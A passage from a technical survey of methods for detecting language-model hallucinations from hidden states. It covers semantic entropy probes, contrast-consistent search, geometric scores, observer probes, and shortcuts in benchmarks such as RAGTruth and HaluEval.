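*Semantic entropy probes* avoid repeated sampling after training. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a logistic regression on hidden states to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low, which requires no reference answers.

For each training question, the model writes one answer using its most probable tokens, and the researchers save a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers, compute the semantic entropy, and divide the questions into a high and a low group. The threshold $\gamma$ between the groups minimises

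$$\sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{j:\,H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

where $\bar{H}_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar{H}_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of the two groups. If four questions have entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.6 and 2.0, a threshold between 0.2 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.10, while one between 0 and 0.2 gives 1.79. The method therefore chooses the first.

The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the type of question. One dataset, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because only a few answers are possible.

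Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes respond to uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data contained no questions with passages.

The probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. On other datasets, their AUROC was higher than that of the correctness-trained probes, by 0.08 to 0.11 for short answers from four models and by 0.02 and 0.06 for longer answers from two 70-billion-parameter models. Kossen and colleagues suggest that hidden states should reflect uncertainty more directly than correctness, because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness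 also depends on facts outside it. A probe trained on correctness may also learn which subjects are hard in one dataset, which doesn't help on another.

These comparisons averaged over layers that performed well for each kind of probe, and finding those layers requires correctness labels. Both kinds of probe used default regularisation. Lee and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can improve an ordinary probe considerably, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap. The probes also performed worse than semantic entropy itself. Like semantic entropy, they miss errors that the model makes consistently, because a misconception it repeats ten times enters the training data as an example of low entropy.

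### Consistency between yes and no

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) could in principle detect repeated errors, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, assume that a model's hidden states represent whether a statement is true and that this representation follows the logical rule that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

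The method turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record the hidden state of each text's last token. From each "Yes" text's hidden state, they subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts, and they do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the easiest difference to find between the two groups would be the final word.

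A linear probe then converts the two hidden states into probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\right)^2+\min\left(p_i^+,p_i^-\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, so the second term is small only if one of the probabilities is close to 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final estimate for "Yes" is the average of $p_i^+$ and $1-p_i^-$, which is 0.85 in the first case.

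Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and questions about a passage. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted for their bias towards one of the two options) and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Another test used a kind of case that agreement methods can't handle, in which the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after.

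Burns and colleagues still used labels in the last step. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false, so they computed the accuracy both ways on the test set and reported the higher figure, which can't be below 50%. They describe a way to determine what a high output means without labels, using statements joined by "and", but they did not use it in their evaluation.

### Features other than truth

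Properties other than truth are also consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could track whether a question has more than ten words by giving 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text of every long question, and doing the reverse for every short one. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe has learned nothing about which answers are correct.

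The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. CCS's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and in many training runs it learned to separate the two words perfectly instead.

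In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probe then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This doesn't prove that the probe had found a representation of what Alice believes because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it could have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

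In another experiment, the prompt gave no explicit opinion about the text to be classified. It showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give, while the others gave the right ones. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

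The success of CCS may not depend on its consistency rule. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction in which data vary most. When applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" hidden states, principal component analysis made similar predictions without using the rule. Both methods seem to find the most prominent difference, which in the original datasets often corresponded to the correct answer.

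Negation can also make the method fail. On LLaMA-30B, probes trained on pairs of simple statements and their negations reached a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. They had usually learned which sentence contained the negation, although subtracting the averages should have removed this difference. Classifiers trained on labels can have a similar problem. *Truth is Universal* cites evidence that those trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Its own classifier, designed to work on both, reached 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements.

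Collin Burns defended the approach in 2022, arguing that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so one could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many such features, because predicting internet text requires information about what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

Adding more rules of logic, for example about statements joined by "and", may not be enough to single out the truth, because a character's beliefs can be just as consistent as the facts. Properties such as "true and widely believed" can also be consistent, since the probability that a statement has such a property and the probability that it lacks it always add up to 1.

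*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to features that are more prominent than truth. Subtracting the averages removes the strongest difference between the paired texts, which is their wording, but the next strongest may not be truth. The paper therefore normalises the hidden states within clusters. If the clusters matched the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts, for instance, subtracting a separate average for each cluster would remove that distraction. Choosing which distractions to remove still requires some idea of what they are.

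Further tests can at least expose a bad probe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) puts an affirmed or negated premise before a statement and checks whether the probe's judgements are consistent. If they aren't, the probe hasn't found anything that should be called a belief. Passing would not prove that the judgements are true, for the same reason that a low CCS loss does not.

### Structure in unlabelled answers

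Other methods start from a large collection of the model's own answers, with no marks for right or wrong, and look for patterns in the hidden states. HaloScope, from 2024, is one example. As Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, implement it, the method first finds the few directions along which most of the hidden states lie. It does this by *singular value decomposition*, which ranks directions by how much of the data they account for. If the columns of *V* are the *k* strongest directions, the score of a new hidden state *h* is the part that they fail to reproduce:

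$$s(h)=\lVert h-VV^{\top}h\rVert$$

Suppose hidden states have two numbers and the strongest direction is (0.8, 0.6). The state (4, 3) lies exactly along that direction, so it scores 0. The state (3, 1) has a projection of (2.4, 1.8) onto that direction, which leaves a remainder of (0.6, −0.8). The remainder has length 1, so the state scores 1.

Scoring a hidden state by its distance from the main directions of variation works if correct answers follow a common pattern and errors depart from it. But a correct answer on an unusual topic can also depart from the pattern, and frequent errors help determine the main directions. One could instead score how far a state extends along these directions, which assumes that errors cause most of the variation. Without labels, it's hard to know which assumption is right, which layer to use, or how many directions to keep. Choosing the layer and number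 of directions by AUROC on labelled answers makes the method depend on labels again.

MIND, also from 2024, creates its own training labels and then trains a classifier on them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version labels an answer as hallucinated if its entropy is above a threshold and as sound otherwise, then trains a small neural network to predict these labels from the hidden states. Like semantic entropy probes, it assumes that uncertain answers tend to be wrong.

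Labels made this way contain systematic mistakes. In the training data, every confident error is labeled as correct and every hesitant correct answer as a hallucination. Collecting more answers would not help, because the new labels would be wrong in the same way.

Damaging an answer on purpose avoids this problem. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own methods swaps names, changes numbers, flips negations or violates stated limits. It then trains a network on the difference between the hidden states of the original and damaged answers. But the inserted errors may not resemble the model's own, and some of the original answers are already wrong.

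In a rerun of 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, HaloScope, MIND and semantic entropy probes each had an AUROC of 0.67 on one of two sets of freely generated answers and about 0.5 on the other. EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.50 on both.

### Geometric scores from a single answer

The least resource-intensive approach needs neither repeated samples nor training data. LLM-Check, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs a finished answer through a language model once and computes a score directly from that model's internal values. According to Li and colleagues, the model can be an auxiliary one, so in principle the method can also check text from a closed model.

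Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, give the formulas for two of its scores. For an answer with *m* tokens, let $H_l$ be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' hidden states at layer *l*. The *hidden score* is

$$\text{HS}=\frac{1}{m}\log\det(H_lH_l^{\top})=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues of $H_lH_l^{\top}$. The calculation resembles EigenScore, but it compares the tokens of one answer instead of the final tokens of several. The assumption is that hidden states are more spread out when the model processes a hallucination.

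The *attention score* uses the weight that each token gives to itself. If $a^{(i)}_{jj}$ is this weight for token *j* in head *i*, and the layer has *n* heads, then

$$\text{AS}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log a^{(i)}_{jj}$$

With a single head and three tokens whose attention weights on themselves are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is (0 − 0.69 − 1.61)/3 = −0.77. Higher scores are again supposed to indicate hallucinations.

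The hidden score depends on the size of the hidden states as well as their variety. Doubling every number in them raises the score by log 4, or about 1.39, although their directions stay the same. Yeats and colleagues also tested *matrix entropy*, which removes the effect of size by dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues before computing the entropy.

They wrote template answers to three kinds of numerical question, introduced different faults into them, and ran Llama-3.1-8B on the text. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault. The last four rows combine all three kinds of question.

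| Fault in the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong product in a multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong year for a historical event | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong count of a word | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Answer repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
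| Hedging words such as "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The scores respond strongly to the form of an answer and less reliably to whether it is true. An AUROC of 0.03 means the hidden score separates conflicting repetitions from correct answers almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. This is probably because repeated sentences have similar hidden states, which reduces the spread. Reversing the score would fix this case but make most of the others worse, so a user would have to know the type of fault in advance. Hedging words also raise the scores, although a hedged answer can be correct.

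Every figure in the table comes from the layer with the highest AUROC on the test data, so labels influenced all of them. The best layers were the 30th and 31st for multiplication, and usually between the 14th and 16th for dates and word counts. Choosing one layer beforehand would have lowered some of the figures. Combining the three kinds of question lowered the AUROC for wrong numbers to 0.60 or less, even with the best layer.

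The answers were also supplied rather than generated by the model. Lee and colleagues found that a direction learned from supplied answers could fail completely on answers a model generated itself, so even the 0.92 for multiplication may not hold for Llama's own mistakes.

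## What hidden states add beyond the output, and flaws in the benchmarks

Most studies of hidden-state detectors report how well the detector works alone, or compare it with one or two simple scores. Neither result shows whether hidden states reveal anything that the prompt, the answer, its token probabilities and a few repeated samples do not. A detector can also do well because wrong answers in the test data differ from right ones in some way unrelated to truth.

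### Adding hidden states to the output

Li and colleagues measured what hidden states add to this output-side information, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and must give its identifier. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist in two public catalogues. A real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as right, so the task tests only for invented identifiers. In the second task, the model picks one of four answers to a question.

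The researchers sorted the output-side information into five blocks:

- the identifiers or answer letter that the model gave
- surface features such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples and, for identifiers, the model's stated confidence
- the prompt

A separate logistic regression turns each block into an error score, and a second-level regression combines the five scores. Li and colleagues then added the score of a hidden-state probe as a sixth input to the second-level regression and measured how much the AUROC rose. They fixed the probe's layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth.

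| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically significant. The gains on identifiers are tiny partly because the output-only detectors were already close to perfect. Qwen's scored 0.989, so even a perfect detector could have added only 0.011. The gains are much more alike as a share of the gap between the output-only score and a perfect score. Adding hidden states closed about 14% of that gap on identifiers for both models, and 16% (Qwen) and 24% (Llama) on multiple choice.

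The near-perfect scores on identifiers may depend on repetition. For Qwen, a classifier that knows only which identifiers an answer contains reaches an AUROC of 0.983. The same invented identifier can appear in answers to several prompts, so a classifier may memorise that it is fake. Li and colleagues tried to keep the identifiers in the training and test data apart, but the answers shared so many of them that 99% ended up in a single group. In a related test, they divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on each set in turn. The output-only detector dropped to 0.81, and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.029. This test also changed the labels, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

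A weak baseline makes hidden states look more useful than they are. When the researchers left out token probabilities and the other signals grouped with them, Qwen's output-only score on multiple choice fell to 0.568. The gain from hidden states rose to 0.257, even though the combined detector's score fell from 0.849 to 0.825. Llama usually explained its choice, and a more complete output-only baseline that included the explanation reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

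Hidden states can still be a more efficient substitute for output-side information. On multiple choice, the probe alone did slightly better than all five blocks together, and it needs only one answer per question, while the output-side detector uses six responses. This comparison covers two models and one subject area. The baseline also left out semantic entropy and represented text only by its words and letter sequences.

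*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on reasoning models, reports that the hidden state at the first reasoning step predicted whether a solution would succeed with an AUROC of 0.787, which was 98% of the score for the complete solution. To check whether the signal is "hidden", the paper compares the probe with a classifier based on word counts from that first step. This is a weak test, because even if the probe predicts better, a reader who can follow the argument could still find the error in the text. A stricter test is to have another language model read the step.

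### Another model's hidden states

In normal use, a transformer's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text it has processed. If those states contain private information about the model's mistakes, that information must come from the weights, for example from how well the model learned a fact. Researchers can test for this by running a second model on the same text and training a probe on its hidden states to predict the first model's errors.

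*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on other models' hidden states, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe used hidden states from the question alone to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. For Llama and Qwen, a probe on the model's own hidden states did no better than the best probe on another model's. Gemma's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 0.02 AUROC on factual questions. No model's own hidden states gave an advantage on mathematics.

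One reason is that models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed also predicts Llama's success fairly well. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states then had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 on factual questions, averaged over layers, but still none on mathematics. The advantage on facts grew towards the later layers, as it would if it came from recalling the fact.

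This is evidence of some private information, but not much. The published figures imply that the probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The selection of questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma's hidden states indicate that Gemma will succeed on one of these questions, they lead to the wrong prediction for Llama.

Experiments on finished answers suggest the same thing. Obeso and colleagues concluded that their probes mostly detect features of factuality that models share, because the probes also worked on other models' text. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used only an *observer*, a model that reads a source text and a continuation that it did not write.

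*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tests the observer approach on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked the parts of the answers that the documents do not support. The observer reads the documents, the question and the answer, and a logistic regression takes the observer's middle-layer hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens, as input. With 15,090 training answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.879 for a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 for one with 14 billion. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data changed the AUROC on those answers by at most about 0.02.

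The observers did much worse when the researchers asked them whether an answer contained unsupported statements, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.73, though the researchers tried only one prompt and did not tune it. Observer states also improved detection when combined with LettuceDetect, a dedicated text classifier that marks unsupported passages. Averaging its score with the largest observer's raised the AUROC from 0.864 for the classifier alone to 0.924.

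Rathmayr and colleagues did not test probes on the hidden states of the models that wrote the answers, so their results don't show what an observer model misses. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) made that comparison in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, on the harder task of finding the first token of each hallucinated passage. Their best classifier found these tokens in text by Mistral-7B slightly better when it used the much smaller model SmolLM2 than when it used Mistral's own hidden states. The area under the precision–recall curve, a measure suited to rare errors, was 0.242 with SmolLM2 and 0.221 with Mistral. With two simpler classifiers, Mistral's own states gave better results. The test data had only 57 such tokens and the researchers trained each classifier once, so the ranking could easily change.

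*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to self-knowledge in general. It describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour, and then training each to predict the other's behaviour on the same data. The outside model predicted the behaviour just as well as the model itself did. Earlier studies of this question had mixed results.

If a probe can detect a model's errors from its hidden states, that is only weak evidence that the model "knows" it is making a mistake, because the hidden states of another model that reads the same text often work almost as well. This is useful for monitoring, however, because an open model can check text from a closed model whose hidden states are inaccessible.

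### Task type as a shortcut

RAGTruth's mix of tasks inflated the results of several earlier detectors. The benchmark combines answering questions, summarising news, and turning structured records into text, and errors are far more common in the last task. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that flags every response to a record-to-text prompt, regardless of its content.

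For answers by Llama-2-7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, which compares a model's use of the documents with its use of stored knowledge, scored 0.733, or 0.746 in a version that works on longer chunks of text. Semantic entropy probes scored 0.714 and SAPLMA 0.704. The rule's scores also had a higher Pearson correlation with the labels than any of these detectors' scores did.

The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule depends only on the share of wrong answers it flags (TPR) and the share of right answers it flags by mistake (FPR):

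$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

The test set has 150 answers by Llama-2-7B for each task. The published figures imply that 123 of the record-to-text answers, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries contain hallucinations. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 answers with hallucinations and 27 of the 224 without, which gives (1 + 0.544 − 0.121)/2 = 0.712.

A detector that relies on the type of task should do worse when all the answers come from one task. Dubanowska and colleagues found this for ReDeEP, SAPLMA and their own logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's hidden states:

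| Task | ReDeEP | SAPLMA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Turning records into text | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Summarising | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| All three together | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Each detector scores higher on the mixture than on any of its parts. Hidden states make it easy to use prompt format as a shortcut, because a linear probe could perfectly separate record-to-text prompts, which have a distinctive data format, from the others. This explains how weak results on three tasks can produce a respectable overall score, though it doesn't prove that every detector relies on the format.

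The detectors also failed on other data. Those fitted on RAGTruth had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Most tests from one RAGTruth task to another also gave AUROCs near 0.5, although SAPLMA reached 0.65 when trained on summaries and tested on record-to-text answers. ReDeEP's settings also depended on the dataset. For Llama-3-8B on the Dolly dataset, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

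Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with simple rules based on the training data and with linear probes. They also recommend tuning and testing on different datasets, even for methods that don't train on error labels.

The scores of Rathmayr and colleagues' observer probes drop less when each task is scored separately. The largest observer had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 on the three RAGTruth tasks, compared with 0.894 overall, so task type explains only a small part of its overall score. Mixing answers from different models also raises the overall score, because models hallucinate at different rates. 9% of GPT-4's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 56% of Mistral-7B's. The average AUROC within the answers of a single model was 0.857.

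Two design choices may help explain why these probes did better than the earlier ones. The first was averaging hidden states over the whole answer, which gave an AUROC 0.10 to 0.12 higher than reading the second-last token. The second was limiting the probe to 512 combined features or using stronger regularisation. With neither restriction, a probe on the largest observer fitted its training answers almost perfectly but scored only 0.80 on new ones.

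### Answers written to be wrong

Many test sets contain deliberately written wrong answers. These may differ from the right answers in style, length or wording, and a detector can learn those differences instead of signs of error. For instance, in the tests by O'Neill and colleagues, GPT-4.1 added an invented detail to news summaries. The observer probe had an F1 score of 0.99 on one set of summaries, but measures of how many of the summary's words and phrases were missing from the article scored within about 0.15 of it. The probe's F1 dropped to 0.75 on short stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier fact, such as a bald character going for a haircut.

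Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for such cues in six test sets, using 22 detectors and 12 models. They report that the prompts in HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer. As a control, they compared the wording of the answers with the reference, using a score that needs no language model. The table gives the AUROC of this control and of three detectors run on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is their own probe, a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers.

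| Test set | Wording control | SAPLMA | DRIFT | Average token log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| RAGTruth | n/a | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The control shows that wording can separate right from wrong answers, but it doesn't show that a detector with a similar score relies on wording. A rerun in which the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions gives more direct evidence: DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Lee and colleagues' mean-shift direction had failed in a similar way.

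Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only SAPLMA and DRIFT, both trained on labelled answers, work consistently. Both averaged an AUROC of 0.88 across the 12 models on HaluBench, but on TruthfulQA SAPLMA averaged 0.71 and DRIFT 0.67, about the same as the wording control.

The study's text and tables conflict in several places. The wording control's score on HaluBench is about 0.50 in the text but 0.77 in the table, which would mean HaluBench also contains strong cues. DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. In the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table gives 0.78 for a probe on how much hidden states vary between samples.

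The observer probes show that hidden-state detectors can work on RAGTruth, so DRIFT's failure there is more likely due to too little training data than to a lack of signal in the hidden states. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, while DRIFT computes 49,164 features for each answer from Llama-3.3-70B.

### Response length

Answer length can also act as a shortcut. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Santilli and colleagues on how uncertainty scores correlate with length, which distorts evaluations. Long answers are more likely to contain an error, so a score that does little more than count tokens would appear to detect errors. If each statement independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with two statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with ten statements has about a 40% chance.

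Automatic labeling can add to the problem if it judges answers by their overlap with a short reference and marks long but correct answers as wrong.

Rathmayr and colleagues checked how much of their result came from answer length. Using length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66 over all of RAGTruth and 0.71 on question answering, but was close to chance on the other two tasks. When they sorted the answers into ten groups by length and compared right and wrong answers only within each group, the largest observer's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the result.

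### Whose answers the token probabilities describe

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results seem to show that token probabilities are nearly useless, whereas other studies have found them to be among the better signals. The difference may depend on who wrote the answers:

| Study and data | Who wrote the answers | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HaluEval and TruthfulQA | someone else | average log-probability | 0.49 and 0.51 |
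| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, RAGTruth | almost certainly other models | average log-probability | 0.52 |
| Chen and colleagues, TriviaQA | the model itself | average log-probability | 0.84 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen on identifiers and multiple choice | the model itself | token scores, agreement between samples and related signals | 0.80 and 0.83 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers in RAGTruth and HaluBench as freely generated by the model. But RAGTruth's expert labels are for answers written in 2023 by six models, none of which is among the 12 in their study. Unless experts labelled new answers, Llama-3.3-70B was scoring text by other models. The HaluBench answers may also have come from elsewhere, since the study lists a single set of 250 right and 250 wrong answers for all 12 models.

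A low token probability means something different when a model scores text it didn't write. If a model always writes its most probable token, a low probability in its own answer shows that much of the probability went to other tokens. In someone else's answer, it may only reflect an unusual phrase. "That would be the city of Hartford" correctly names Connecticut's capital, but few models would begin an answer that way. The false answer "The capital of Connecticut is Boston" has one improbable word among several very predictable ones, so its average log-probability may well be higher.

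Who wrote the answers probably explains much of the conflict, but the studies also used different models and questions, and Li and colleagues' figures combine token probabilities with repeated samples. Token probabilities can also provide some usable information about supplied answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a classifier on several features of the token log-probabilities, including the minimum, the variance and the trend over the answer. It scored 0.52 on RAGTruth and 0.87 on HaluEval and MedHallu, where the plain average was at chance, although it may have learned to recognise the style of the planted errors in those two datasets.

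## Transfer to other tasks, domains and languages

A detector is most valuable where nobody has labelled any errors, so it has to work on text unlike the text used to fit it. Dubanowska and colleagues' detectors, fitted on RAGTruth, failed on SQuAD. The training data may have been poor, or the models may have no common signal of error for a detector to find.

### One signal or many

Evidence for a general signal includes a 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that a language model's hidden states for simple true and false statements separate along a straight line. They used the difference between the two groups' averages as a truth direction. Classifiers trained on simple statements also worked on more complex ones. If one direction marks truth on every subject, a detector trained on labels from any convenient dataset would work on all of them.

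Supporters of this view can also explain some classifiers' failures on new data as a fault of the training data. *Truth is Universal*, the 2024 paper on negated statements, describes two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses under negation. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second equals the first for affirmative statements and has the opposite sign for negated ones. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two numbers. If it gives them equal weight, they cancel out on every negated statement, and it does no better than chance. Training on both kinds of statement would make it rely on the first number alone.

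Orgad and colleagues argue instead that models have several separate signals, each tied to a skill. Recalling a capital city, working out a sum and deciding whom a pronoun refers to may involve different parts of a network, and each can go wrong in its own way. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't require these failures to produce a shared internal signal. If the signals are separate, a probe should transfer between tasks that need similar skills and fail on tasks that need different ones.

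The two sides mostly rely on different kinds of text. The evidence for a general direction comes largely from statements supplied to the model, many of which it can easily judge. Orgad and colleagues used answers that the models wrote themselves, where an error often means that the model lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it. A general direction could therefore exist for statements a model can judge but be of little use for finding the model's own mistakes. Lee and colleagues' mean-shift direction, for example, worked on supplied answers but not on Qwen's own.

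### The words that carry the answer

Before testing transfer, Orgad and colleagues looked for where a probe works best. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and let the models answer freely instead of forcing a one-word reply. The ten datasets cover trivia, questions that combine several facts, film casts, questions with a supporting passage, arithmetic, film reviews, logical inference and two tests of what a pronoun refers to. One of the pronoun tests, Winobias, checks for gender stereotypes with sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design."

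Earlier probes usually read the last token of the answer or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues read the *exact answer tokens*, which are the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The first row shows the best result among scores based on output probabilities or logits.

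| Detector | TriviaQA | Winobias | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best output score | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The signal is fairly strong at the end of the question, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at the answer. Output scores also tend to improve when averaged over only the answer tokens, because this excludes filler.

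Whether the probe beats the lowest probability among the answer tokens on TriviaQA depends on the model. For the base version of Mistral, the lowest token probability has an AUROC of 0.85 and the probe has 0.84. For the base version of Llama, both score 0.82. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, the AUROC of the lowest token probability falls to 0.74, so part of the probe's advantage there comes from a weaker baseline.

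A detector also has to find the answer tokens. For open questions, the researchers' software first searched the response for the reference answer, and used a language model only if it found no match. Users have no reference answer, but in a separate check on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, each model extracted the short answer from its own response 95% to 99% of the time.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

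Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. At first sight the results supported a general signal, since most scores were above 0.5. But the researchers had reported the larger of two values:

$$\max(\text{AUROC},\ 1-\text{AUROC})$$

They did this to catch cases where a signal exists in both datasets but points in opposite directions. A probe that scores 0.35 on a new dataset carries information, because reversing its predictions would give 0.65.

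For a user, though, a probe with an AUROC of 0.35 is worse than guessing. The user can't tell that it needs reversing without labelled answers from the new task, which they don't have. The rule also raises the scores of useless probes. If such a probe's AUROC varies by chance around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC averages about 0.516. The researchers also chose the layer and token that worked best on the dataset they were testing, which again requires labels from the new task.

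Even with these advantages, the probes rarely did much better than a score that needs no training, the lowest raw output value among the answer tokens. When Orgad and colleagues subtracted this score's AUROC from the probes' AUROC, most of the apparent transfer disappeared. The remaining transfer was mainly between tasks that need similar skills: trivia, multi-fact questions and film casts in one group, and pronouns and logical inference in another. One exception was that a probe trained on trivia worked on arithmetic, but a probe trained on arithmetic did not work on trivia. The researchers could not explain this.

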